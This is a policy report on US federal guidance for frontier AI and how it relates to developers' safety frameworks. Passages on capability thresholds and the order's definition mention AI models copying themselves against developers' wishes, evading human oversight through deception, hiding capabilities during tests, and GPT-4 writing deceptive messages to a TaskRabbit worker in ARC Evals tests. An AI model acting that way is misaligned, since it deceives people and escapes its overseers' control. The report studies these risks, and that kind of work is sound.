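# US federal guidance on frontier AI and what it took from developers' safety frameworks

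## The documents, the agencies and the order in which they came

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the large language models behind the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT. In 2023 the US government began to set out what it expected of the companies that build them, first through a presidential order and later through draft guidance from a standards agency and testing agreements with two of the companies. Over the same period the companies published policies, known here as developer safety frameworks, that named dangerous abilities a future model might have and promised precautions if one did. The federal documents and the frameworks used much the same vocabulary and often recommended much the same practices. How much of this the government took from the companies depends partly on what a framework contains, what each federal document was for,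 and which came first.

### How a developer safety framework works

Anthropic, which makes Claude, was the first major developer to publish a framework. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and covered only catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2023). It defined these as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The company saw two likely sources of such harm. People might deliberately misuse a model, for example to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Or a model might act on its own, copying itself and gathering resources against its developers' wishes.

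Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The next level, ASL-3, began at a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A model would cross the misuse threshold if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm". The increase could come from giving more people a dangerous ability, making an attack cheaper or opening up a new method. Anthropic measured the increase against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, so a model that only repeated information from those sources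 would not cross the threshold.

Two further rules made the threshold stricter than it sounds. Anthropic counted anything a model could do after extra work costing less than 1% of its training cost, such as fine-tuning (a short round of additional training) or connecting it to software tools. Anthropic also disregarded the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly undo that training for less than that 1%.

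Anthropic set its autonomy threshold at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks but gave no number for its misuse threshold. It left the meaning of "substantially" to be worked out with outside specialists, starting with biological weapons, and acknowledged that experts still disagreed about how an attack would unfold.

The policy set a testing schedule so that Anthropic would notice a model approaching a threshold before it crossed it. Anthropic committed to testing a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, the computing power that the training would have needed without improvements in technique) and also every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed to design the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger was expected. If a model narrowly passed one test, its effective compute could grow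 at most fourfold before the next, which would still be within the sixfold margin.

Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. Before letting anyone use the model, including its own staff, Anthropic had to meet further conditions. The most demanding was red-teaming, a structured attempt to make a system fail or cause harm. World-class experts would spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each subject, and the model would pass only if they got no significant help towards causing a catastrophe. Refusals and misuse filters did count in this test, because the experts were attacking the product as users would meet it.

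Finally, Anthropic promised to pause training and investigate if a model triggered a test's warning before the safeguards were ready. If the test proved too cautious, the company could write a better one, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would secure the weights, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

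All of this depended on Anthropic's own governance, because the company gave no regulator or other outsider the power to enforce the rules. A Responsible Scaling Officer would report to the board every quarter, and the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic governance body. Anthropic also reserved the option to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards disaster.

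OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, covered cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI rated a model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. A model would rate high on CBRN threats if, for example, it gave meaningfully better help that enabled someone with only an introductory undergraduate biology course to create such a threat. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that rating was high or below.

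Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) defined Critical Capability Levels as the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm. It described plans for "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model was approaching one of these thresholds. The response it described was looser than the pause Anthropic had promised, consisting of a mitigation plan that would take account of the overall balance of benefits and risks.

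They announced this on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the format became nearly an industry norm, at least on paper. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set out promises that leading AI companies had agreed to make. Sixteen companies had signed, according to a UK government press release. Those without a framework agreed to publish one, with thresholds for intolerable risk, before a summit in France in early 2025. In the most extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all.

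### What the federal documents could compel

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, and it binds departments and agencies. It can reach a private company only through a power the president already holds, usually under a statute, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. President Joe Biden signed the order most important to this report on 30 October 2023. The official text, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), consists largely of tasks and deadlines for federal officials.

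One part of Biden's executive order applied directly to companies. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a large general-purpose model that could do serious harm to security or public health. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over private industry in the interest of national defence. The reports were therefore legally required, but the Secretary could only demand information under this provision, not forbid a company to train or release a model.

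The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a non-regulatory agency in the Department of Commerce that has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than 120 years. Biden's order gave it 270 days to write guidelines on developing AI safely and on red-teaming, with the stated aim of encouraging standards that industry would agree on. After the order, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside NIST to test advanced models and write such guidelines.

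The U.S. AI Safety Institute released its first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also numbered NIST AI 800-1, on 26 July 2024, the 270th day. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* introduced it as a set of voluntary best practices. The draft set seven objectives and defined an objective as "an aspirational outcome". Under each, it listed suggested practices that might not suit every case. A developer could use another method, ideally with a written explanation of why it worked at least as well.

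The U.S. AI Safety Institute issued a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on 15 January 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft added the word "voluntary" to the opening sentence, but the legal position was the same in both drafts.

NIST's advice might have gained some force through the reporting duty in Biden's executive order, which covered a model's results in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". Once NIST had finished that guidance, the government could have demanded to see how a company performed under it. NIST AI 800-1 was still a draft when the order was revoked, so the reporting duty had little time to give NIST's advice this force.

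The institute's access to unreleased models depended on the developers' consent. On 29 August 2024 it announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do together and usually carries less legal weight than a contract. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to major new models before and after their release, joint research, and feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements. The institute announced no power to delay a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

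NIST and the institute could publish recommendations, test the models that companies chose to hand over and comment on what they found. They could not demand a model, make a company follow a practice or delay a launch. Under the arrangement, only the Secretary of Commerce could compel companies to act, and that power ended when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The Congressional Research Service identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. NIST had released its second draft five days earlier and was due to take comments until 15 March, so the order behind it was no longer in force for most of the comment period. The institute had also cited the National AI Initiative Act and a national security memorandum of October 2024 as bases for the draft.

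The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, announced the institute's conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In slides from the same month, NIST (2025) described CAISI as still part of NIST and as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

Trump returned to frontier models a year later. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June, gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine certain models before release. The order specifies that nothing in that part authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. It legally requires less of developers than Biden's order, which made reports compulsory, although the institute's access to models rested on the voluntary agreements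 of August 2024.

### The sequence

*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the earliest document in the series, came from the White House and the companies together. It contains promises by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, including one to test their systems before release. Biden announced the promises on 21 July 2023.

| Date | Event | Force on developers | Source for the date |
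|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments | Public promise | White House |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect | Company policy | Anthropic |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act | Federal Register |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI issues its Preparedness Framework (Beta) | Company policy | OpenAI |
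| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind announces its Frontier Safety Framework | Company policy | Dragan and colleagues |
| 21 May 2024 | Companies agree to the Seoul commitments | Public promise | UK government |
| 26 July 2024 | First draft of NIST AI 800-1 | Voluntary guidance | NIST |
| 29 August 2024 | US AISI announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Access by consent | NIST |
| 15 January 2025 | Second draft of NIST AI 800-1 | Voluntary guidance | NIST |
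| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Ends the order's reporting duty | Congressional Research Service |
| 3 June 2025 | Lutnick announces that US AISI will become CAISI | Testing still by consent | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary review before release | Federal Register |

When Biden signed his order, the only major developer's framework in force was Anthropic's, which was 41 days old. Four days before the signing, on 26 October, OpenAI (2023) described a Preparedness Framework still under development. OpenAI released that framework seven weeks after the order, and Google DeepMind released its own more than six months after. Where the order resembles either of these later frameworks, its drafters cannot have copied the published version. The companies may have followed the government, or both may have drawn on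 something older.

Anthropic's policy is the only developer framework that federal guidance could have borrowed from directly in 2023, but the dates are weak evidence that it did. Six weeks was enough time for a White House drafter to read the 20-odd-page policy, but much of the long order may already have been written when the policy came out. Policy proposals may also have influenced Anthropic, which described its commitments as partly in the spirit of those then emerging in the UK, the EU and the US.

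By July 2024, NIST's staff could consult all three frameworks and the Seoul commitments, so they could have borrowed from any of them in their drafts. A fair comparison has to use the versions of the frameworks available then, because the companies have since rewritten them. OpenAI announced a revision on 15 April 2025 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.1 by April 2026.

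## How to tell a borrowing from a shared source

In this report, the US government borrowed from a developer if a federal document or agency took a term, rule or practice from that developer's own policy. The policy can be a published safety framework or a way of testing models that the developer had already adopted and publicly described. The developer need not have invented the idea, but officials must have got it from the developer. Similarity between two texts doesn't prove borrowing, because both may draw on a third.

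Evidence for a borrowing comes in five grades, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit citation | The federal text names the developer's policy as a source for the point | Drafters may cite a policy to illustrate an idea they already had |
| Distinctive shared wording | An unusual phrase appears in both texts | Both may have copied it from a third text |
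| Same structure of rules | Several rules fit together in the same way, such as a test result that triggers a halt until safeguards are ready | People working on the same problem may reach the same solution |
| Practice carried over | The same people or companies followed the practice first on their own and later with the government | People who change jobs may leave their employer's views behind |
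| Mere resemblance | Both texts treat the same subject in similar terms | Almost anything could explain it |

Resemblance alone does not support a claim of borrowing. A citation supports one only for the point it accompanies. For example, the U.S. AI Safety Institute cited four developers' frameworks in its July 2024 draft, but for its advice on transparency reports it cited the White House's 2023 commitments and an index of company transparency.

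Evidence from people's careers needs particular care. Tantum Collins, co-author of a 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, spent five years at Google DeepMind before he joined the government. He handled AI issues at Biden's National Security Council, according to Penguin Random House's author page, *Tantum Collins*. He could well have brought ideas from the developer to the White House. But a profile from the research centre GovAI, also titled *Tantum Collins*, puts him at Harvard for the 2023–24 academic year, so he may have been outside government when Biden signed the order. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* cautions that two other officials' ties to a think tank do not show that it or its donors dictated their opinions.

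### Two tests that can defeat a claim

A developer's policy can be the source of a federal text only if the policy is older, which rules out OpenAI's published framework as a source for Biden's order. The dates need to be compared separately for each practice, because companies often adopt a practice before writing it into a policy, and officials may see drafts that the public does not.

A federal text and a developer's policy may also share an idea because both took it from an older source. In that case, the claim that the government borrowed from the developer is supported only if the two texts share something the older source lacks, and even then the evidence may be weak. For example, the July 2023 commitments mention biological, chemical and radiological risks, while Anthropic's policy and Biden's order both add nuclear weapons. Either could have taken that addition from other uses of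 "CBRN", an old defence acronym for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

### The July 2023 commitments

The voluntary commitments are the most important alternative source. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all made them before any of the three published a framework, and the White House was already working on its executive order when it announced them. The White House published the full text of the eight commitments in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Those that concern particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Ee and O'Brien highlighted this explicit focus on frontier models in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*.

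Three of the commitments overlap with later federal guidance:

- **Red-teaming.** The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, with help from independent experts, for every major public release of a model within scope. They would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the use of tools (including control of physical systems), models' capacity to copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias.
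- **Weight security.** They would treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, restrict access to staff whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights in a suitably secure environment.
- **Information sharing.** They would work towards sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. To do this they would set up or join a forum for developing and adopting common safety standards.

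The Safety Institute's July 2024 draft advises developers to limit access to weights within the organisation and guard against insiders. Companies had already accepted these measures at the White House a year earlier, so the advice need not have come from developers' safety frameworks. But the White House commitments contain no capability threshold and no promise to pause training, so if later federal guidance includes either, it must have come from somewhere else.

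How much the government borrowed from developers depends partly on whether the commitments count as developer policy, and there is a reasonable case that they do. The companies made the promises, and the White House described them as ones the companies "have chosen to undertake immediately". OpenAI published the same red-teaming list on its own website, in *Moving AI governance forward*. In May 2024 it described testing its models under "our Preparedness Framework and voluntary commitments", which gives the two similar status. Industry also had some say over the agenda. After Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives in May 2023, the White House held a further meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request.

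The case against treating the voluntary commitments as the companies' own policy is that the government was involved in the text from the beginning. Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that the administration had brokered the safeguards. The White House consulted 20 other governments about them, and the companies intended them to last only until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. When eight more companies signed on 12 September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". That month, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) also added a qualification missing from the July text, asking companies to attend to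 the listed risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A company's own policy also would not normally bind 15 firms in identical words.

The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 are better treated as a joint source than as developer policy. The White House did not say who had drafted which clause, but it convened the companies, published the text and presented it as preparation for its own executive order. A federal document that repeats the commitments is therefore at least partly repeating the government's own earlier work. A single practice within them can still be credited to a developer if the company was already following it before July 2023.

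### Research papers, an outside evaluator and RAND

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) set out much of the logic of a safety framework four months before Anthropic's policy took effect. It proposed that developers test weaker models for early warning signs before a large training run and test again at regular intervals during it. Sufficiently worrying results would justify delaying or pausing the run. Before release, the results would inform the decision on whether to deploy the model and with what safeguards, and outside auditors would make their own assessments. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, among them cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and "self-proliferation", which includes a model's ability to escape its environment and run copies of itself.

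The paper gives tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of an extreme risk. Anthropic's framework later defined a catastrophe using the same financial figure and a lower death toll. The paper also told developers to write internal policies for responding to test results, which is roughly what the frameworks became. If a federal document connects a dangerous test result to a pause, its drafters could have found that connection in the paper without reading any company's policy.

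However, ten of the paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Jack Clark, at Anthropic. Allan Dafoe, one of the DeepMind authors, later co-wrote the company's announcement of its own framework. No company had adopted the paper as policy, so federal use of its ideas would show the influence of developers' employees but would not be a borrowing as defined above.

Paul Christiano, another co-author, was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became METR. Shevlane and colleagues report that ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. In the GPT-4 tests, the team used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website. ARC was neither a developer nor a government agency, so testing by outsiders before release cannot be credited to the companies alone.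 The tests did require the companies' consent, however, as did testing under the later federal agreements.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. It called for safety standards, reports that would let regulators see what developers were building, and ways to enforce compliance, possibly including licences. Biden's order included work on standards and a reporting duty but no licensing system.

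This paper also has the closest match in wording. One of its examples of a dangerous capability is "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". In the Federal Register text of Biden's order, the definition of a dual-use foundation model includes "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Two groups of writers are unlikely to have come up with such an odd phrase independently, so the order's drafters probably took it from the paper, unless both used some earlier text. The dates allow this, since the paper came out before Anthropic's framework.

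Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI developer: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm. A ninth worked on it as an OpenAI contractor. The others came mostly from universities, think tanks and a law firm. According to the paper, being listed did not mean that an author or their employer endorsed all of it. Because seven people were authors of both papers, agreement between the two is weak evidence that an idea was widely held in 2023.

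RAND, a policy research organisation, may have contributed more directly to the order. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains both the reporting duty and NIST's instructions. According to the letter, however, a RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also claimed that the order adopted all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress on 19 September 2023, the same day Anthropic's policy took effect.

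Cruz opposed the order and portrayed it as a plan to control speech, so his account of RAND's motives deserves caution. RAND's role in drafting the order does not depend on that account, and it makes RAND another possible source of the order's contents. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so RAND may have passed on Anthropic's ideas, but his seat does not show that any particular rule reached the order this way. The White House also did not adopt everything Matheny wanted. Anderljung and colleagues quote him calling for a licensing regime, which the order left out.

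### Red-teaming, an old term with a new use

Armed forces used "red teams" to play the enemy in exercises, and computer-security specialists adopted the name for staged attacks on an organisation's systems. The government's use of the term alone is therefore no evidence that it borrowed from AI companies. In computer security, the defenders often do not know that a test is under way. SSTI still used this sense in its account of the July 2023 commitments, where it explained red-teaming as testing a system without the knowledge of the team that built it.

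Biden's order defined AI red-teaming differently, as an organised search for a system's flaws, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. The flaws could include harmful or discriminatory outputs and unexpected behaviour as well as security holes. This is much closer to what AI companies had been doing. In its October 2023 update for the UK's AI safety summit, OpenAI said external red-teamers had tested GPT-4 before its public release for its ability to help with CBRN weapons, and for cyber risk, risks from tool use, and self-replication.

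Those four subjects correspond to the first four in the White House commitments, in the same order. OpenAI wrote this description three months after the commitments and may have arranged it to match them, so the similarity doesn't show that the White House copied OpenAI's programme. The May 2023 paper is better evidence because it predates the commitments. It describes the self-proliferation tests by ARC Evals, and tests by OpenAI and its red-teamers of GPT-4's cyber abilities and its ability to buy certain chemicals. Testing at OpenAI therefore covered at least three of the four subjects before the commitments existed, regardless of who drew up the list.

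Most likely, the companies and their outside testers adapted red-teaming from security to look for dangerous capabilities, and the government then took up the adapted version, partly through the commitments. That version is probably a borrowing from the companies and ARC Evals, but not every federal use of the term is. The July 2024 draft recommends cybersecurity red teams to find out how hard it would be to steal a model, which is the older security practice. It also recommends red teams to find out whether attackers could get past a model's safeguards and misuse its capabilities, and there the companies' influence is much more likely.

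### Map, measure, manage and govern

NIST's own vocabulary is an easier case because it came first. The agency launched its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, in January 2023, according to Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). The first developer framework followed about eight months later. NIST's guide groups risk management into four functions. "Govern" means building a culture and procedures for dealing with risk, "map" means working out what the risks are in context, "measure" means assessing them, and "manage" means acting on the results. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides each function into categories and subcategories, and says the resulting actions are not a checklist and not necessarily a sequence of steps.

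The July 2024 draft describes itself as building on this guide and offers best practices to "map, measure, manage, and govern misuse risks". If a developer's framework uses the same four verbs, the company got them from NIST or from someone who had read NIST. The guide was also a starting point for the commitments, in which the companies named it as an example of the shared standards they might adopt, and for Biden's order, which directed NIST to write a companion to it for generative AI.

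The four verbs, however, are so broad that almost any precaution fits under them, wherever it came from. A recommendation to set a risk threshold or halt development could appear under "manage" and still have come from a developer's framework, so each recommendation has to be traced separately.

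## Dangerous capability as a trigger for reporting: Executive Order 14110

Biden's order made the developers of "dual-use foundation models" report to the Commerce Department. It defined these models largely by their dangerous abilities, much as Anthropic had defined its thresholds a few weeks earlier. Under the order, however, such abilities triggered only disclosure, not the stronger safeguards or pause that Anthropic's thresholds triggered. Because officials needed a way to identify these models before they were trained, the reporting requirement depended in practice on computing power.

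### The definition in section 3(k)

The official text in the Federal Register combines four conditions about a model's design with one about its abilities. The model must be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that it learns by predicting parts of its training data, such as the next word in a sentence, without people labelling the examples. The design conditions exclude small models and specialised ones, such as a program that only plays chess.

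The remaining condition is that the model performs at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order introduces its three examples of such tasks with "such as", so a model could also qualify through some other serious risk.

Anthropic's 2023 policy set no minimum model size and did not require a model to be general-purpose, so a small or specialised model could have crossed one of its thresholds and still fallen outside the federal definition. Both documents call AI "dual-use", which is weak evidence of a link because US export controls already used the term for goods with civilian and military applications, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains.

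The order's first example of a dangerous capability was substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. This most resembled Anthropic's misuse threshold, since both concerned what a model adds to people's existing abilities. Unlike Anthropic, the order did not specify what to compare the model with. Its example covered only help to non-experts, whereas Anthropic's threshold also covered new methods of attack that an expert might use. But the order set no minimum scale of harm comparable to Anthropic's thousands of deaths.

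**Cyber operations.** The order describes a model that enables powerful attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. Anthropic's policy had no threshold this specific. It listed cyber threats as a form of misuse and required red-teaming of ASL-3 models to cover cybersecurity, but left the detailed threat models to later work with experts. The closest match was in its early guesses about ASL-4, where AI might become the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks.

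The order's last example of a dangerous capability is making it possible to evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. Anthropic's nearest equivalent was its autonomy threshold, which concerned a model's ability to copy itself and keep running, but a model could do that without deceiving anyone. Anthropic discussed deception mainly as a problem for testing ASL-4 models, which might hide their capabilities.

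A model meets the definition even if its developer provides it with technical safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting its unsafe capabilities. For example, a chatbot that refuses all questions about nerve agents would still qualify if it could help a novice make one after the refusals were removed.

Like the order, Anthropic's policy gave no credit for safeguards, because a thief could cheaply remove a model's refusals. Both also counted what a model could do after modification, but Anthropic's policy limited the cost of the modification, while the order required only that it be easy. This is the closest match between the order's definition and Anthropic's policy. However, anyone who counts what a modified model can do has little reason to give credit for safeguards that the modification would remove, so two groups of drafters could have arrived at both rules independently.

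### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports "on an ongoing basis" from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or had shown an intent to do so.

| Subject | What the company had to disclose | Nearest rule in Anthropic's 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training plans | Current and planned work to train, develop or produce a model | Internal forecasts of a model's abilities before each training run |
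| Security of training | Physical and cyber protections for the integrity of the process | Need-to-know limits on access to training techniques for ASL-3 models |
| Model weights | Who owns and holds them, and how the company protects them | A required level of protection against theft |
| Red-team results | Performance in tests based on NIST guidance, and steps taken to meet safety objectives | Expert red-teaming that an ASL-3 model must pass before use |

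Protecting the integrity of training means preventing tampering, such as planting corrupted data, while protecting model weights mainly means preventing theft. The order required companies to describe their security in both areas but set no standard for it, whereas Anthropic had committed itself to one.

NIST had not yet written its red-teaming guidance, so the order specified what companies had to report in the meantime. They had to include the results of any red-teaming they had done on:

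- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- self-replication or propagation.

Unlike the definition, the interim list omits deception and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but includes tool use and self-replication. It therefore corresponds more clearly to Anthropic's concern with models that copy themselves. NIST's guidance on misuse was still a draft when the order ended, so the interim list probably applied for as long as the reporting duty lasted.

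The interim rule covered only tests that a company "has conducted", so a company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no such results to report. Anthropic, by contrast, had committed to testing on a fixed schedule.

A separate duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster (a group of connected machines that can train a model together) to report its existence, location and total computing power. These reports would have shown officials who could train a very large model, including organisations that had not announced plans to do so. Anthropic's policy contained nothing similar.

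Section 4.2(a) did not require a company to stop developing or releasing a model. A developer could have reported that its model gave substantial help with a biological weapon and released it the next day without breaching the reporting duty. Anthropic's policy would have barred the release of such a model until it had passed expert red-teaming. The order required companies to report what they had done "to meet safety objectives" but did not specify those objectives. Officials might have responded to an alarming report with informal pressure or another legal power, but this provision gave them only the information.

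### Why computing power stood in for capability

The order told the Secretary to define the technical conditions that would bring a model or cluster within the reporting duty. Until then, three interim thresholds applied:

- **Most models:** more than 10^26 operations in training, where an operation is a single arithmetic step.
- **Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA:** more than 10^23 operations.
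- **Computing clusters:** machines in a single data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Training would take longer in practice because real clusters run below their theoretical maximum. The cluster threshold therefore covered facilities that could train a reportable model within weeks.

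Computing power is a practical trigger because a developer can estimate it from its plans, and the order required reports on planned training, when there was no model to test. More computing power has also generally produced more capable models, so a high threshold should cover those most likely to have new dangerous abilities. Anderljung and colleagues had made this argument in July 2023 and suggested 10^26 operations as an example threshold.

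This approach is weak because the number of operations does not measure danger, so the threshold can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Developers also find ways to get the same abilities from less computation. Anthropic's measure, effective compute, was meant to allow for such improvements, but the order used a raw count and relied on the Secretary to update the threshold. Anthropic also used its measure to schedule tests rather than to decide which models its rules covered.

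The order does not explain why the biological threshold was a thousand times lower. Presumably, its drafters thought a specialised model could be dangerous at a much smaller scale. Such a model might not meet the definition's requirement of being applicable across a wide range of contexts, but the interim conditions applied the reporting duty to "any model" above the threshold. Here, the computing test may have covered models outside the definition it was supposed to implement.

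For large language models, a common estimate of the computing power used in training is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training data. For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), counted such a multiplication and addition as two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

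Take a model with one trillion (10^12) parameters, trained on 16.7 trillion (1.67 × 10^13) tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations

This model would be almost exactly at the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion (4.05 × 10^11) parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion (1.56 × 10^13) tokens:

6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

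That is 38% of the threshold, even though the model has many times the minimum parameters in the definition. A model with 20 billion parameters would need about 830 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, some 50 times as much data as the trillion-parameter model in the first example. The computing threshold therefore excluded many models large enough to meet the definition. In September 2024, BIS wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". At that stage, the duty was useful mainly for giving the government notice of future models.

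### How much came from developers

Neither the definition nor section 4.2 cites a company's policy. However, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) says the order as a whole "built on the voluntary commitments" that 15 companies had made in 2023.

The interim red-teaming list supports that account. Its four subjects are the first four in the July 2023 commitments, in the same sequence, although the executive order narrows the weapons category to biological weapons. Under the commitments, companies were also to consider how AI could lower barriers to entry for making weapons, which is close to the executive order's language. OpenAI and its outside testers had already covered most of these subjects, so the reporting of red-team results was partly borrowed from developers' practice, by way of the jointly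 produced commitments.

The definition's examples match Anderljung and colleagues' paper more closely than they match Anthropic's policy. Besides the phrase about evading human control, the paper's short list of possible dangerous capabilities includes enabling a non-expert to design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons, and offensive cyber capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm. All three of the order's examples therefore have a counterpart in that list, which was public two months before Anthropic's policy took effect. No company had adopted the paper as policy, so the match does not count as borrowing from a developer.

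The computing thresholds and cluster reports also had sources outside the companies' frameworks. In a July 2023 comment to the government, CNAS (2023), a national security think tank, recommended setting thresholds for frontier models and tracking data centres that could train them efficiently. Anthropic's use of computing power to schedule tests resembles the order's thresholds only in a general way.

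The order's treatment of safeguards and easy modification is the best candidate for a direct borrowing from Anthropic. Its structure is similar to Anthropic's, but the two share no distinctive wording, the order does not cite Anthropic, and the drafters had little time to copy. Borrowing is possible, but this evidence is too weak to make it the most likely explanation. The order did not adopt Anthropic's most distinctive rule, the promise to pause if safeguards were not ready.

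### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The order relied on the Defense Production Act without saying which section gave the Secretary power to demand reports. The Institute for Law & AI identified section 705 as the main basis, and BIS later quoted that section in its proposed rule. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when it is needed to administer the Act, including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence.

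BIS had mostly used section 705 for surveys of an industry's condition at a single point in time. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it had last surveyed the US AI sector in 1994. An open-ended reporting requirement was therefore unusual, as was such an assertive use of the power in peacetime. In 1992, President George H.W. Bush had objected that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would intrude on the people who owned and worked in American businesses. His objection had no legal force, but it shows that concern about the section predates the dispute over AI.

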